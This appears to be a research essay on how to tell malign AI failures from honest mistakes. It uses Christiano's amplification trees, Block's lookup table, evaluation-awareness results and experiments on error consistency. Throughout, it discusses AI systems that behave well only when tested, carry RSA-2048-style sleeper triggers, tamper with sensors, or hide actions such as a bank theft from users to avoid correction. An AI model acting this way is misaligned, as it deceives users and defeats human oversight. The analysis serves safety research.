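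She can also check what the tree knew before she corrected it. Suppose she asks what happens to a saver who withdraws money from the fund after three years. C, which hasn't heard of the penalty, answers that the saver gets everything back. If B mentions the penalty here but leaves it out when someone is about to invest, it can't plausibly claim ignorance. If B were more careful to hide what it knew, it would also give the wrong answer here, and would have to keep pretending whenever the penalty might be relevant.

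Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because resisting correction is also behaviour. A tree might want to help and yet treat every warning about a fund as a recommendation. That explanation would be bizarre if the nodes were people, but it would be harder to dismiss for a distilled model, which may have learned strange shortcuts. The test is therefore less conclusive for models than for people.

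### A tree that improves only while someone is watching

Suppose B's dishonest helper can tell when someone is testing the tree. He accepts the correction, stops recommending the fund while the investigator is present, and resumes when she leaves. During the test, B improves exactly as C does.

This doesn't defeat the wide dispositional reading in principle. B and C still have different dispositions, because even after the correction B would recommend the fund to an unobserved user and C wouldn't. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, just as a glass in a locked cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it. But the investigator can't observe how B treats unobserved users. A tree's dispositions might therefore settle what it is aiming at even if no test could reveal them.

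### Do dispositions fix an aim?

Block gives a reason to doubt that even a complete set of dispositions would settle the matter. He argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any remark. He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

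The machine can hold any conversation for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. People watching either game might take him for a genius until they learned his method.

Suppose someone builds a machine of this kind to give financial advice. Its table contains C's reply to every possible conversation, including those in which the user mentions the penalty and those nobody observes. The machine has all of C's dispositions, so under the wide dispositional reading it is trying to help. But it only looks up replies in a table, so it is far from clear that it is trying to do anything.

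Who wrote the table also matters. An honest author who has never heard of the penalty would recommend the fund to the 100 users, but would also write sensible replies for users who mention such a penalty. Suppose instead that the author is a swindler who will get a share of the penalties and is certain that no user will ever mention them. He can write the same sensible replies, because he expects them never to be used and they will look good if anyone inspects the table. The two tables could be identical, but the honest author's 100 bad answers would be benign mistakes, while the swindler's would be malign because he chose them for the harm they would do. If the same table came about by accident, a case Block also considers, the bad answers would be neither.

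So in principle, the wide dispositional reading preserves every difference that would change an answer in some circumstance. It erases differences in how the answers come about, such as whether anything in the tree represents what the user wants, or whether someone chose an answer because it would hurt the user.

Block also discusses the "perfect actor" objection that someone could behave exactly as if he were in pain without feeling any. An actor might likewise have no wish to help, only an overwhelming wish to seem helpful. This objection is weaker for helping than for pain, because if he would help in every possible circumstance, even when nobody could ever find out, it is hard to see how he isn't trying to help. He may have an ulterior motive, but a nurse who works for the money is still trying to help her patients.

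To protect the behavioural account from counterexamples involving actors and paralysed people, Block suggests defining intelligence as a capacity, which someone may have without using it. This doesn't work for aims, because B has the capacity to give all 100 users good advice but doesn't do so.

#### How functionalists can answer

A functionalist who accepts the causal-role reading can agree with Block about the table. No state in the machine represents what the user wants and guides its answers, because the programmers stored each reply separately. If someone changes one stored reply to a user who needs a house deposit, the replies to her other questions about the deposit stay the same. In a tree that keeps a record of her needs, changing that record would alter many answers. An investigator could discover this difference by interfering with the messages, but not by asking questions.

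Others might reply that the machine is impossible, or that it has some intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* treats these as perhaps the only options for someone who thinks that the right behaviour logically guarantees intelligence. The case for the second option is that the machine processes information, if inefficiently, and that we might credit it with some intelligence for this together with its conversation. We could credit it with aims in the same way, especially if a user can correct it and see its later answers improve.

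A more modest view is that the right behaviour guarantees intelligence in the physical world as we know it. Block puts the number of hour-long conversations at about 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. The encyclopedia cites computer scientist Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries. Block answers that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build it.

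He is right about definitions, but the sizes still matter to engineers. No real tree could store a separate reply for every conversation, so a tree that stays helpful across a huge range of circumstances must work out its answers from something smaller, and a record of what the user wants is an obvious candidate. Wide dispositions are therefore good evidence for the kind of state that the causal-role reading requires, even if they aren't the same thing. The encyclopedia notes that this sort of argument has a gap, because ruling out a giant table doesn't rule out every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

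Daniel Dennett proposed to close the gap by requiring an intelligent system to avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task, as well as to respond sensibly. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the system. Block also imagines devices that might meet the condition and still not think, such as a robot that uses a theory of someone's psychology to work out what she would say. In one version, much like Searle's room, the robot contains a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and works out her replies from a manual.

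This case is close to distillation, since a distilled model might work by predicting a helpful tree's answers. A functionalist could argue that the model is trying to help if its prediction uses a state that represents the user's wants and that state guides the answer. Block would doubt this, since he thinks that working with descriptions of someone's thoughts may not amount to having them.

The two descriptions of the model sometimes imply different advice. Suppose engineers train it to imitate C, and it learns about the withdrawal penalty from some other source. A model that is trying to help will warn the 100 users, but one that is only predicting C will recommend the fund, because C would have. An investigator who found that the second model knew about the penalty might mistake it for B, although no part of it is trying to make anyone lose money.

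### What a finite test can reveal

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what an evaluator can learn about a system that may react to being tested. The system's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the style of the questions, even if the system doesn't understand that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro proves that if two systems behave identically in every situation the evaluator can observe, no test confined to those situations can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere.

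In the proof, the probability of any record of the test depends on the evaluator's questions, the signals present during the test, and the system's responses. If all three are the same for both systems, every possible record is equally likely for both, so an evaluator can only guess which system produced it. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional result, which doesn't apply if something else fixes how the system behaves outside the test.

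He illustrates it with three agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts used later do. One agent avoids lava regardless. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third wants to take as few steps as possible, and follows the safe path only when there are enough guardrails to suggest a test. All three can pass the test, though the second is fragile and the third is taking advantage of the test's design. Santos-Grueiro notes that the second and third agents' dependence on the test looks the same during the test. If both later end up in the lava, you can't tell from the accident alone which agent was fragile and which was exploiting the test.

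Given finite evidence, then, the investigator using the wide dispositional reading cannot distinguish C from any version of B that behaves like C in every situation she observes, even though the trees have different dispositions.

According to the encyclopedia, enough long and varied conversations can make the chance of passing the Turing test by luck as small as one wishes. Repeated testing would also expose A, which can only get a perfect score by luck. It wouldn't necessarily expose a version of B that feigns improvement, because that version doesn't depend on luck.

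Suppose the investigator thinks B and C are equally likely, and that one in five trees like B can feign improvement every time. If the tree improves when she corrects it, the probability that it is B falls from 50% to about 17%. Ten more successes leave it at 17%, because a tree like B that passes the first test will pass the rest. If she thinks nine in ten could feign improvement, the probability falls only to 47%. The value of the test therefore depends on her estimate of how many trees like B can feign improvement, which she can't get from the test itself.

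Hiding is difficult, however, if a tree can't easily recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and real use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any set of responses. I is the amount of information, in nats, that the signal gives about whether a test is under way. The limit assumes that tests and real use are equally common. If a tree can guess with 55% accuracy whether it is in a test, I is about 0.005, so V is at most 0.1. B's rate of bad advice could then be at most ten percentage points higher in real use than in tests.

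A tree with such a poor signal would also be easy to catch. If B recommended the fund whenever it guessed that nobody was testing it, it would fail 45% of the tests and pass ten in a row only about once in 400 attempts. With a signal that is right 99% of the time, it would pass all ten about 90% of the time and still cheat 99 of the 100 users.

High-stakes questions probably provide good signals. In real use, the user transfers £250,000 to the fund, which an investigator can't reproduce without putting someone's savings at risk.

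Splitting questions up may help, because a node that sees only part of a question usually has less information with which to recognise a test. If B's dishonest helper is asked only what the fund charges for early withdrawals, he may be unable to tell whether the question comes from an investigator or from a user about to invest. He then has to lie to both or to neither, unless other nodes pass him hints. A distilled model might read the whole question, so it could recognise a test that no single helper would have noticed.

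## Can the difference be restated without appeal to motives?

If a tree's answers can't show whether its failures are malign, an investigator has to look at how the tree produced those answers. With a person she would look for a motive, but a tree may have no single mind that could have one. AI researchers have suggested other things she could check, such as whether some process in the tree favours harmful answers, whether the tree knows that an answer will do harm, or whether the harm is part of the reason the tree chose the answer. She can start any of these checks without first settling whether a tree can want anything.

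### Pressures towards harm

Yudkowsky worried that well-meaning people might together carry out a plan that none of them understands. In his comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that unalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system" and doesn't appear by magic. An optimisation pressure is anything that makes a process favour some outputs over others, such as a reward in training, a vote among nodes or a search through possible plans. Christiano aimed to build weak agents with no harmful pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability but no such pressures, and repeat.

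A critic later thought Christiano was claiming to have removed the pressures. Christiano answered that removing them was a goal, and listed the ones that worried him. People in the tree might deliberately do something dangerous to keep up with competitors, ideas might compete for attention, and a node might occasionally start pursuing its own ends. The critic also pointed out that people who delegate work are often let down by self-serving delegates. Christiano thought this was a poor comparison, because all of evolution has pushed human delegates to serve themselves. But the nodes of HCH are people with that same history, so his reply works better for trees of specially trained models than for the ideal case.

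Harmful pressure doesn't require a harmful motive. In a March 2018 essay, Christiano described a powerful AI that searches for sequences of actions whose predicted results look good to human judges. The judges see only what the sensors show, and it is often easier to make the sensor readings look good than to make the world good. A search for high scores is therefore also a search for ways to tamper with the sensors unnoticed.

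The same thing could happen on a small scale with savings. Imagine that engineers reward an adviser for the balance on the user's monthly statement, and that two funds both earn 6% and charge 1%. One deducts the charge from the balance each month, while the other collects it later and leaves it off the statement. The user ends up with the same amount either way, but a search for the highest balance on the statement will select the second fund because its charge is hidden, even though nobody wanted to hide anything from her.

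Christiano's safety condition is meant to exclude this. The AI should never, on any input, choose an action because it is bad, and no behaviour should score higher because it is bad. For example, if the AI deceives its operator so that she can't interfere, the deception must not raise its score, even if it helps the AI make more money. The condition still allows bad actions chosen for other reasons. An adviser who recommends the second fund because its name comes first in the alphabet has made a poor choice, but didn't make it because of the hidden charge.

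An investigator has to examine the trained agent as well as its reward, as Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem shows. Engineers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube. It is much harder to test whether the program does only that, and doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Christiano replied that training optimises an agent only for what it rewards, but may produce an agent that itself optimises for something else. The agent's actions then reflect both the reward and its own goal. Christiano hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the agent's workings could examine it well enough.

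#### What "because it is bad" means

The phrase "because it is bad" could easily suggest a motive again. When we say that someone did a thing because it was cruel, we usually mean that he wanted to be cruel. But "because" can also refer to the kind of comparison that defines harmful selection. If both funds had shown the charge, the search would not have favored either one. An investigator can check this by changing the statement, without mentioning a motive.

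"Bad" is harder to define. Christiano left the definition open in the essay, but his leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour. That definition is circular if a corrigible system is one that is trying to keep people informed and in control. Armstrong (2018) observed in *The limits of corrigibility* that nobody knew how to ensure even that an AI's answers were informative or accurate. Christiano agreed, and added that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, it had "definitely not been pinned down yet".

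An investigator could avoid the circularity by listing effects, such as leaving the user with a false belief about her money or making it harder for her to withdraw it. Someone would still have to judge what a user needs to know and when she is really in control. That judgement is difficult, but it is about people and doesn't depend on the tree's motives.

A more serious difficulty is that a system might turn against its user without any pressure in that direction. In a discussion of the basin of attraction, one commenter imagined a corrigible AI that tends to adopt its user's attitudes. The AI learns from a psychology textbook how much the user loves her best friend, reads a book on consciousness which argues that a little of the friend lives in the user's mind, and begins to care about the friend too. It then resolves to always help the user unless she tries to hurt her friend. It is no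 longer corrigible, though nobody rewarded disobedience and no search favoured it.

The commenter admitted that this was a made-up, anthropomorphic story, and thought the case for the basin relied on stories of the same kind. A defender of the basin replied that goals can drift in any system, whatever its objective. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that unalignment always results from specific pressures. Christiano's condition would catch this AI once it began choosing actions that kept the user from overruling it, but wouldn't catch the earlier change that led to those choices.

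### Two ways to use a guess about the user

Sometimes the pressure comes from how a question is worded. For example, a tree might ask what is best according to V, its description of the user's values, instead of what it should do given that V is its best guess at those values. An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording matters.

According to the tree's description, the user wants long-term growth, and there is an 80% chance that this is right. Otherwise, she needs a house deposit by spring. A growth fund is worth £10,000 to her if she wants growth, but costs her £20,000 if she needs the deposit. A cash fund is worth £2,000 either way. Asking her costs £100 in time and annoyance.

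| | Value if V is certainly right | Expected value if V is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the growth fund | £10,000 | £4,000 |
| Choose the cash fund | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Ask her, then choose | £9,900 | £8,300 |

If a tree treats V as settled, asking the user has a cost and no benefit. The tree also has a reason to keep her from interfering. If it expects a 20% chance that she will move her money from growth to cash, then leaving her free to do so costs £1,600 on average, as measured by V. A tree that treats V as a guess would pay up to £4,400 for her answer.

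Wei Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include the uncertainty, so that both questions would lead to the same behaviour. Christiano answered that the tree also has to represent the fact that V is supposed to be *her* values, since otherwise it can't tell what would count as evidence about them. Another reader asked whether a better model of the user or milder optimisation would help. Christiano thought that asking which behaviour is best according to V would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation.

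The example supports his point. Asking is worth the £100 only if the chance that she needs the deposit is above about 0.5%. A tree that had wrongly become 99.9% sure of growth would therefore stop asking just when it most needed correction. Christiano wants the tree to avoid incorrigible steps as well as to calculate. If a node works backwards from the user's values and starts planning to make sure "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, it should notice that this step is bad.

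That solution relies on someone to notice. "What should I do?" is a safer question largely because it leaves room for a person's good will and her sense of what it is to be helpful. Christiano said he didn't know exactly what the person should do to be corrigible. He was also unsure whether the nodes could carry a desire to be corrigible through the whole process, though it looked feasible to him, and he expected it to require a larger tree for the same performance. So we can describe the dangerous pressure by contrasting the questions, without mentioning motives, but the remedy seems to depend on the person's motives.

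### Ideas that spread because they persuade

A tree can also select answers in a way nobody designed. Suppose a person deep in the tree ignores her question and instead writes that the user urgently needs to know something, and gives a gripping argument for it. The person above finds it compelling and passes it on, and so does the next. If many such messages start at the bottom, the most persuasive ones are the most likely to reach the top, whether or not they are true.

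A tree with three subquestions per node and ten levels below the adviser has 3^10 = 59,049 people at the bottom. If one in 10,000 of them writes such a message, there will be about six. Each message must go through nine people to reach the adviser. If each of them passes on a gripping message 90% of the time, about two will arrive on average. A dull message that each person passes on half the time is about 200 times less likely to get through. Christiano worried about vastly larger trees, with perhaps 10^100 people, in which selection among ideas could be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

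This is a good case for looking at selection instead of motives, because no node has to mean any harm. But it isn't obvious that the tree selects anything for being harmful. A false warning that the banks are about to fail spreads because it is gripping, and the harm is a by-product, since an equally gripping true warning would have spread just as well.

If the warning adds that nobody who doubts it should be allowed to reply to the user, it will spread further than its rivals because it prevents people from correcting it. This version does violate Christiano's condition, because it succeeds through an effect that leaves the user misinformed, even if the person who added the sentence sincerely believed it. An investigator who only asked the nodes about their motives would find nothing wrong.

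A stricter rule against selecting answers for any quality that makes harm more likely would condemn far too much, even if it covered the plainer warning. It would condemn an adviser for choosing clear words, because they make him more persuasive when he is wrong as well as when he is right.

Christiano's own remedy, from the same series of essays as his account of ascribing beliefs, is a filter. One part of the tree reads a transcript of another part's work, looks for the best argument against it, and decides whether that argument is good enough to reject the work. It does this three times and takes the majority decision. If the work fails, the tree returns a special symbol instead of an answer. Voting suits this task better than it suits choosing a fund, because the question has only two possible answers.

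If a piece of work becomes malign with probability ε, and a check takes k times as much effort, the check goes wrong with probability about kε. The probability that at least two of three checks go wrong is then about 3k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 100, that is about 3 in 100 million. With k at 1,000, it is about 3 in a million, so the filter would be less reliable than the work it examines. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent of the input, but a gripping message is dangerous because it affects many readers in the same way.

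The main hope for the filter is that a sufficiently well-informed tree could expose a harmful process running on top of the people in it. The process presumably "knows" why its tricks work on those people, so the tree would know this too. This is plausible for a calculating manipulator, but much less so for an idea that spread through luck and selection, since nobody may ever have worked out why it persuades people. The idea might still count as having that knowledge under Christiano's generous way of ascribing beliefs, but then it is hard to be confident that the tree would have it too.

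### What a tree knows

Knowledge can also separate malign failures from mistakes directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) counts a failure as misalignment if the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and as a mistake if the AI didn't know its outputs would lead to harm the developer didn't intend. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

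This definition refers to the developer's intentions but not the AI's. That makes it useful for indifferent systems, which are hard to classify under Christiano's distinction. Thirteen bored people who know about a fund's withdrawal penalty but can't be bothered to mention it are neither trying to make the user lose money nor making an honest mistake. Under the knowledge criterion, their failure is misalignment, like the dishonest helper's in Tree B, while Tree C's advice is a mistake because it comes from ignorance.

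The criterion also gives engineers a goal, an overseer who knows everything the AI knows. In Christiano's example, an AI asked to write original literature copies from an obscure book. An overseer who can't search every book may never find out, but one who knows whatever the AI knows will recognise the copying and can penalise it.

The argument that this should work starts with U(a), which is how good an action a really is. The overseer gives each action the reward r = E[U(a)], where the expectation uses her own beliefs. If the AI chooses action a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns the higher reward, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. Anyone who trusts her beliefs over the AI's, and over his own, should expect the same. The choice may still turn out badly, but that would be a mistake rather than a malign failure, because it could only come from something the overseer, and therefore the AI,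 didn't know.

This assumes that after training ends, the AI still chooses whatever would earn the higher reward. It might instead have learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. During training it may not believe it will ever betray anyone, so the overseer has no such belief to share. It would know what it was doing when it started causing harm, but by then it would no longer have an overseer. Christiano proposes searching during training for situations in which the AI would behave unacceptably, including hypothetical ones, since nobody can factor the number to run the test.

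#### When no node knows

The word "know" is the hardest part of the criterion to apply to a tree. Suppose one helper in the savings tree knows that the fund keeps 40% of early withdrawals, another knows that the user needs her money by spring, and neither fact reaches the adviser. If he then recommends the fund, nobody in the tree knows that the advice will cost her money, because nobody has both facts.

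Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from what its members know between them. By that standard, the tree knows that its advice is harmful, so its failure is malign. But the standard becomes less useful as trees grow. If each of thirteen nodes knows 20 separate facts, there are 33,670 pairs of facts that might together imply some harm. With 364 nodes, there are over 26 million. A large tree would count as knowing about almost every harm it caused, so almost none of them would count as honest mistakes.

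The opposite standard, that a tree knows only what some single node knows, is too lenient. A dishonest designer could send questions about penalties to one helper and questions about timing to another, and make sure that no node receives both answers. No node would know about the harm, so the failure would count as a mistake, even though the designer arranged the tree to produce it.

A compromise would be to ask the tree, which is how Christiano identifies the beliefs of HCH. If someone asks "Will this user lose money if she buys the fund?", the adviser may send for both facts and answer correctly. But he may have worked it out only because someone asked, in which case the tree that gave the original advice could have found out about the harm but hadn't. We distinguish a doctor who knew that a drug would hurt a patient from one who could have looked it up, and we usually blame the second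 for carelessness.

The most workable standard is probably that a tree knows about a harm if some node that can affect the answer has all the relevant facts. In the savings tree, this could be the adviser or a lower node whose warnings the adviser reads. An investigator could check by following the messages. The standard makes the tree's knowledge depend on its organisation as well as its members, as it should, but it doesn't catch the designer who keeps the facts apart. For that, the investigator would have to ask why he organised the tree as he did, which is a question about selection or his motives.

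Distillation creates a similar gap. A lookup table like the one in *Nuances with ascription universality* knows nothing, so all its harmful answers would count as mistakes unless the knowledge criterion also covers the knowledge of the process that filled in the table.

### Intention as a pattern of causes

Knowing about a harm isn't the same as intending it. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express this difference in terms of causes. They propose that if you intend an outcome, and someone guarantees it will happen whatever you do, you lose your reason for acting as you did.

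Let EU(a) be the agent's expected utility from an action a, and let O be some outcome. In simplified form, the agent intends to affect O by doing a if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a),

where the maximum is over the alternative actions a′. The full definition also handles actions with several purposes, by fixing several outcomes together and leaving out any that the comparison doesn't need.

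Suppose two dishonest helpers both know that the user will have to withdraw her money early and pay a £100,000 penalty. One receives 5% of any penalty, which here is £5,000. The other receives a flat £1,000 commission when the user buys the fund and nothing from the penalty. Each would value the satisfaction of giving honest advice at £100.

| | Share of penalties | Flat commission |
|---|---|---|
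| Recommend the fund | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| Give honest advice | £100 | £100 |
| Give honest advice, with the penalty guaranteed | £5,100 | £100 |
| Give honest advice, with the sale guaranteed | £5,100 | £1,100 |

If the penalty were certain whatever he recommended, the first helper would rather be honest, so he intends to affect it. The second would still recommend the fund, so he does not intend to affect the penalty. Both would be honest if the sale were certain, so both intend the sale, which for the first helper is a means to the penalty. Both know what will happen to her, so the knowledge criterion does not distinguish them. Under the causal definition, her loss is a means for the first helper and a side effect for the second.

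This distinction matters to engineers because, if they found a way to spare users the penalty, the first helper would look for a way round it and the second wouldn't object. But a definition of malign failure based on intention alone is too narrow, because it excludes the second helper's failure even though he knew the user would lose £100,000 to him.

The causal approach can also partly explain what "trying to help" consists of, which the absence of harmful pressure or guilty knowledge doesn't. An honest adviser recommends a cash fund so that the user will have her deposit by spring. If the deposit were guaranteed, he would have no reason to prefer that recommendation, so he intends her to have it. Thirteen people who answer accurately because they are paid by the hour would give the same answers even if the deposit were guaranteed, since their pay wouldn't change. They don't intend her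 to have the deposit, even though their answers help her get it.

#### Whose utility?

The definition needs a utility function, which describes what the agent wants, so it explains intentions partly in terms of wants. This is reasonable for the two helpers, because we know how they are paid, but much less reasonable for the tree. We could use the adviser's utility function, but he may not understand the plan. We could give the tree a utility function of its own, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any pattern of answers is compatible with any wants, given a suitable account of how the tree plans. So an investigator who chose the utility function would largely be choosing the tree's intentions.

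*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related definition for causal models of an agent's decisions, and shows how to use it to infer the intentions of language models and of agents trained by reward from their behavior. To apply this to a tree, an investigator could tell the nodes that, whatever advice the tree gives, the user will pay the penalty and everyone who profits from it will be paid. If the tree then gives honest advice, it had been recommending the fund for the sake of the penalty.

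The experiment works on the tree as a whole, so she doesn't need to know how any node is rewarded. But the tree must understand the guarantee, believe it and adjust its answer. A helper who suspects a trap may pretend not to care. In a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, news of the guarantee may never reach anyone who can use it, and a tree that never adjusts its answer would appear to have no intentions, good or bad.

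The persuasive message is a harder case. An investigator can't assure a piece of text that it will survive and then see whether its behavior changes. The message has no utility function and can't choose between alternatives, so on the causal definition it doesn't intend to mislead the user. But the version that keeps critics away from her survives because it does so, and anyone who wants to call that a malign failure has to rely on this selection.

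### Breaking into the bank

In an example from Wei Dai, an AI that is told to make money hacks into its user's bank, not realising that she would think this wrong. The example is awkward for all of these proposals. Christiano calls the error a failure of competence. He doesn't think such errors are avoidable in general, but he expects a competent AI to avoid this one, and he doesn't think it is severe enough to take a system out of the basin of attraction.

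Another commenter on Dai's post called it a failure of intent. He distinguished two meanings of "corrigible". A system has consequence corrigibility if it is good at producing outcomes that leave people in control, and intent corrigibility if it meets Christiano's condition that it never chooses an action because the action is bad. For a failure of consequence, he imagined a user who doesn't mind the hacking so long as she stays out of jail. The AI underestimates the police, and they catch her. She loses control of her life even though the AI did its best to keep her out of prison.

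The commenter thought the AI in Dai's case had made a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised it too hard. It hadn't asked her to clarify anything or considered safer methods, such as imitating what a person would do, or quantilisation, which means choosing at random from among the better plans instead of the best one. It could have avoided the error without knowing more about her morals if it had known that optimising an approximate goal often leads to bad results.

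An invented example supports him. An AI considers 900 honest plans and 100 dishonest ones, and its model of the user's morals correctly rules out 95 of the dishonest plans. Only five of the remaining 905, or about 0.6%, are dishonest. But if these five are all more profitable than any honest plan, an AI that takes the most profitable plan will always choose one of them, so a small gap in its knowledge of the user's morals reliably leads to dishonesty. If it chose at random from the most profitable tenth, it would pick a dishonest plan only about 6% of the time.

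There is a harmful pressure in this AI, though not quite the kind that Christiano's condition forbids. The AI chooses the theft because it is profitable, not because the user would object to it, and it would just as readily have chosen an equally profitable plan that she approved of. Whether to call this a failure of intent depends on which question the AI was answering. If it asked what was best according to its model of her, the fault lies in how it uses what it knows about her, and a cleverer AI of the same design would find more ingenious crimes. If it asked what it should do given its best guess, and thought she wouldn't mind, Christiano's description fits better.

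Small changes to the case separate the proposals:

| What happened | Selection | Knowledge | Causal intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't know she would object, and hid only from the bank | Not chosen for harm to her | Mistake | Intended the money |
| It knew she would object, and hid nothing from her | Not chosen for harm to her | Misalignment | Intended the money, with her objection as a side effect |
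| It knew she would object, and hid the theft so that she couldn't stop it | Concealment chosen because it kept her from intervening | Misalignment | Intended to keep her ignorant |

By all three proposals, as in Christiano's account, an AI that hides the theft from her isn't trying to do what she wants. The proposals give different answers about an AI that knows she would object and carries on openly. The proposal based on knowledge gives the better answer here, since an assistant who robs a bank knowing his employer would object isn't trying to do what she wants, even if he tells her about it.

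The knowledge criterion is less clear when the AI is unsure. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that she would object, it doesn't know that she would, but it knows enough to ask. Another participant in the discussion argued that corrigibility therefore depends on recognising high-impact actions reliably, because an AI that can't do this won't know when to check with anyone. Christiano disagreed. He thought that an AI that fails to recognise an important moral decision may do great damage without behaving incorrigibly, and that the remedy is to make it more competent.

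His position has a practical advantage because he treats incorrigible behaviour as something the AI does. The AI might hide a theft to escape correction, or cut back its usual ways of reporting to people or inviting them to correct it. He thinks engineers have a better chance of preventing such acts than of preventing every misunderstanding. An investigator can also look for them. If the AI usually tells the user where each payment came from, but left that out only for the money from the bank, she has good reason to doubt that it simply misunderstood her morals.

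## What have experiments and incidents shown about telling the two apart?

It is tempting to think that a system with the wrong goal will fail in the same way every time, while a merely incompetent one will fail at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measurement on roughly this idea. They gave single language models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split each model's error into two parts:

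error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same errors and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest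 ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

They treat errors dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, but an honest blind spot also produces bias. Consider the three trees that answered a million questions about money. Tree A made random mistakes, Tree B had a dishonest helper, and Tree C gave the same answers as B because nobody in it knew about a withdrawal penalty. If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, and we use squared error, A's error-incoherence is 0.999. For B and C it is 0, since each gives the same 100 bad answers every time. The measure therefore separates A from B but not B from C.

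A malign failure can also look like variance. If B's helper avoided an obvious pattern by lying about a random tenth of the high-stakes questions, the tree's error-incoherence would be 0.9. Christiano's model of an agent that turns adversarial on rare occasions would score close to 1.

Voting makes the measure even harder to interpret for a tree. Suppose an honest model learned something false in training, so it always gets the same five questions in a thousand wrong, and it errs 1% of the time on each of the rest. Variance then accounts for about 66% of its error. If three copies vote, most of the random errors disappear and variance accounts for only about 6%, even though the copies have the same motives as the single model. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers did reduce error-incoherence.

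The measure belongs to the output reading, since it uses only a sample of answers. It also needs a right answer to compare them with. The open-ended safety questions had no right answer, so the researchers could report only how much the responses varied. Amplification is meant for questions of that kind. An investigator could still learn from the variance, because a failure that disappears when she asks again is unlikely to come from a settled aim.

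### Trees of people judging film reviews

Ought (2020), a research non-profit, tested whether people who each saw only part of a problem could together judge claims about film reviews they hadn't read. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the goal was to learn how viable amplification and related approaches to alignment are. The experiments involved no machine learning.

An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. The tree accepted a claim only if every step passed.

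Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgements. Without an argument, judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the trees accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, using settings chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances rare. But under another reasonable setting, they accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Ought called the method brittle because different judges gave the same step very different ratings.

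In about half of these arguments, the expert was defending a claim they believed to be false. The experiment therefore tested whether honest people with a limited view of the material would catch something like a dishonest node, and sometimes they didn't. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. A quotation about "rich kids angry at their parents" seemed to support it, but the full review made clear that the characters were older. The evidence against the claim was spread through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Wei Dai had a similar worry about translation, that a tree may lose whatever its members can't pass on in small pieces.

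Ought measured accuracy, so these results also bear only on the output reading. It counted a false claim that got through as the same error whether the judge had misread a quotation, stopped paying attention or wanted the claim to pass. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how well a tree can filter bad arguments, but none about whether the tree was trying to filter them.

### The same model, alone and in an organisation

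*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an organisation of copies of the same model in different roles, using 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the system wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, such as one about discriminatory lending that led to a $355 million settlement. In the other two, the system wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

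A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also rated single agents higher on ethics, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for organisations.

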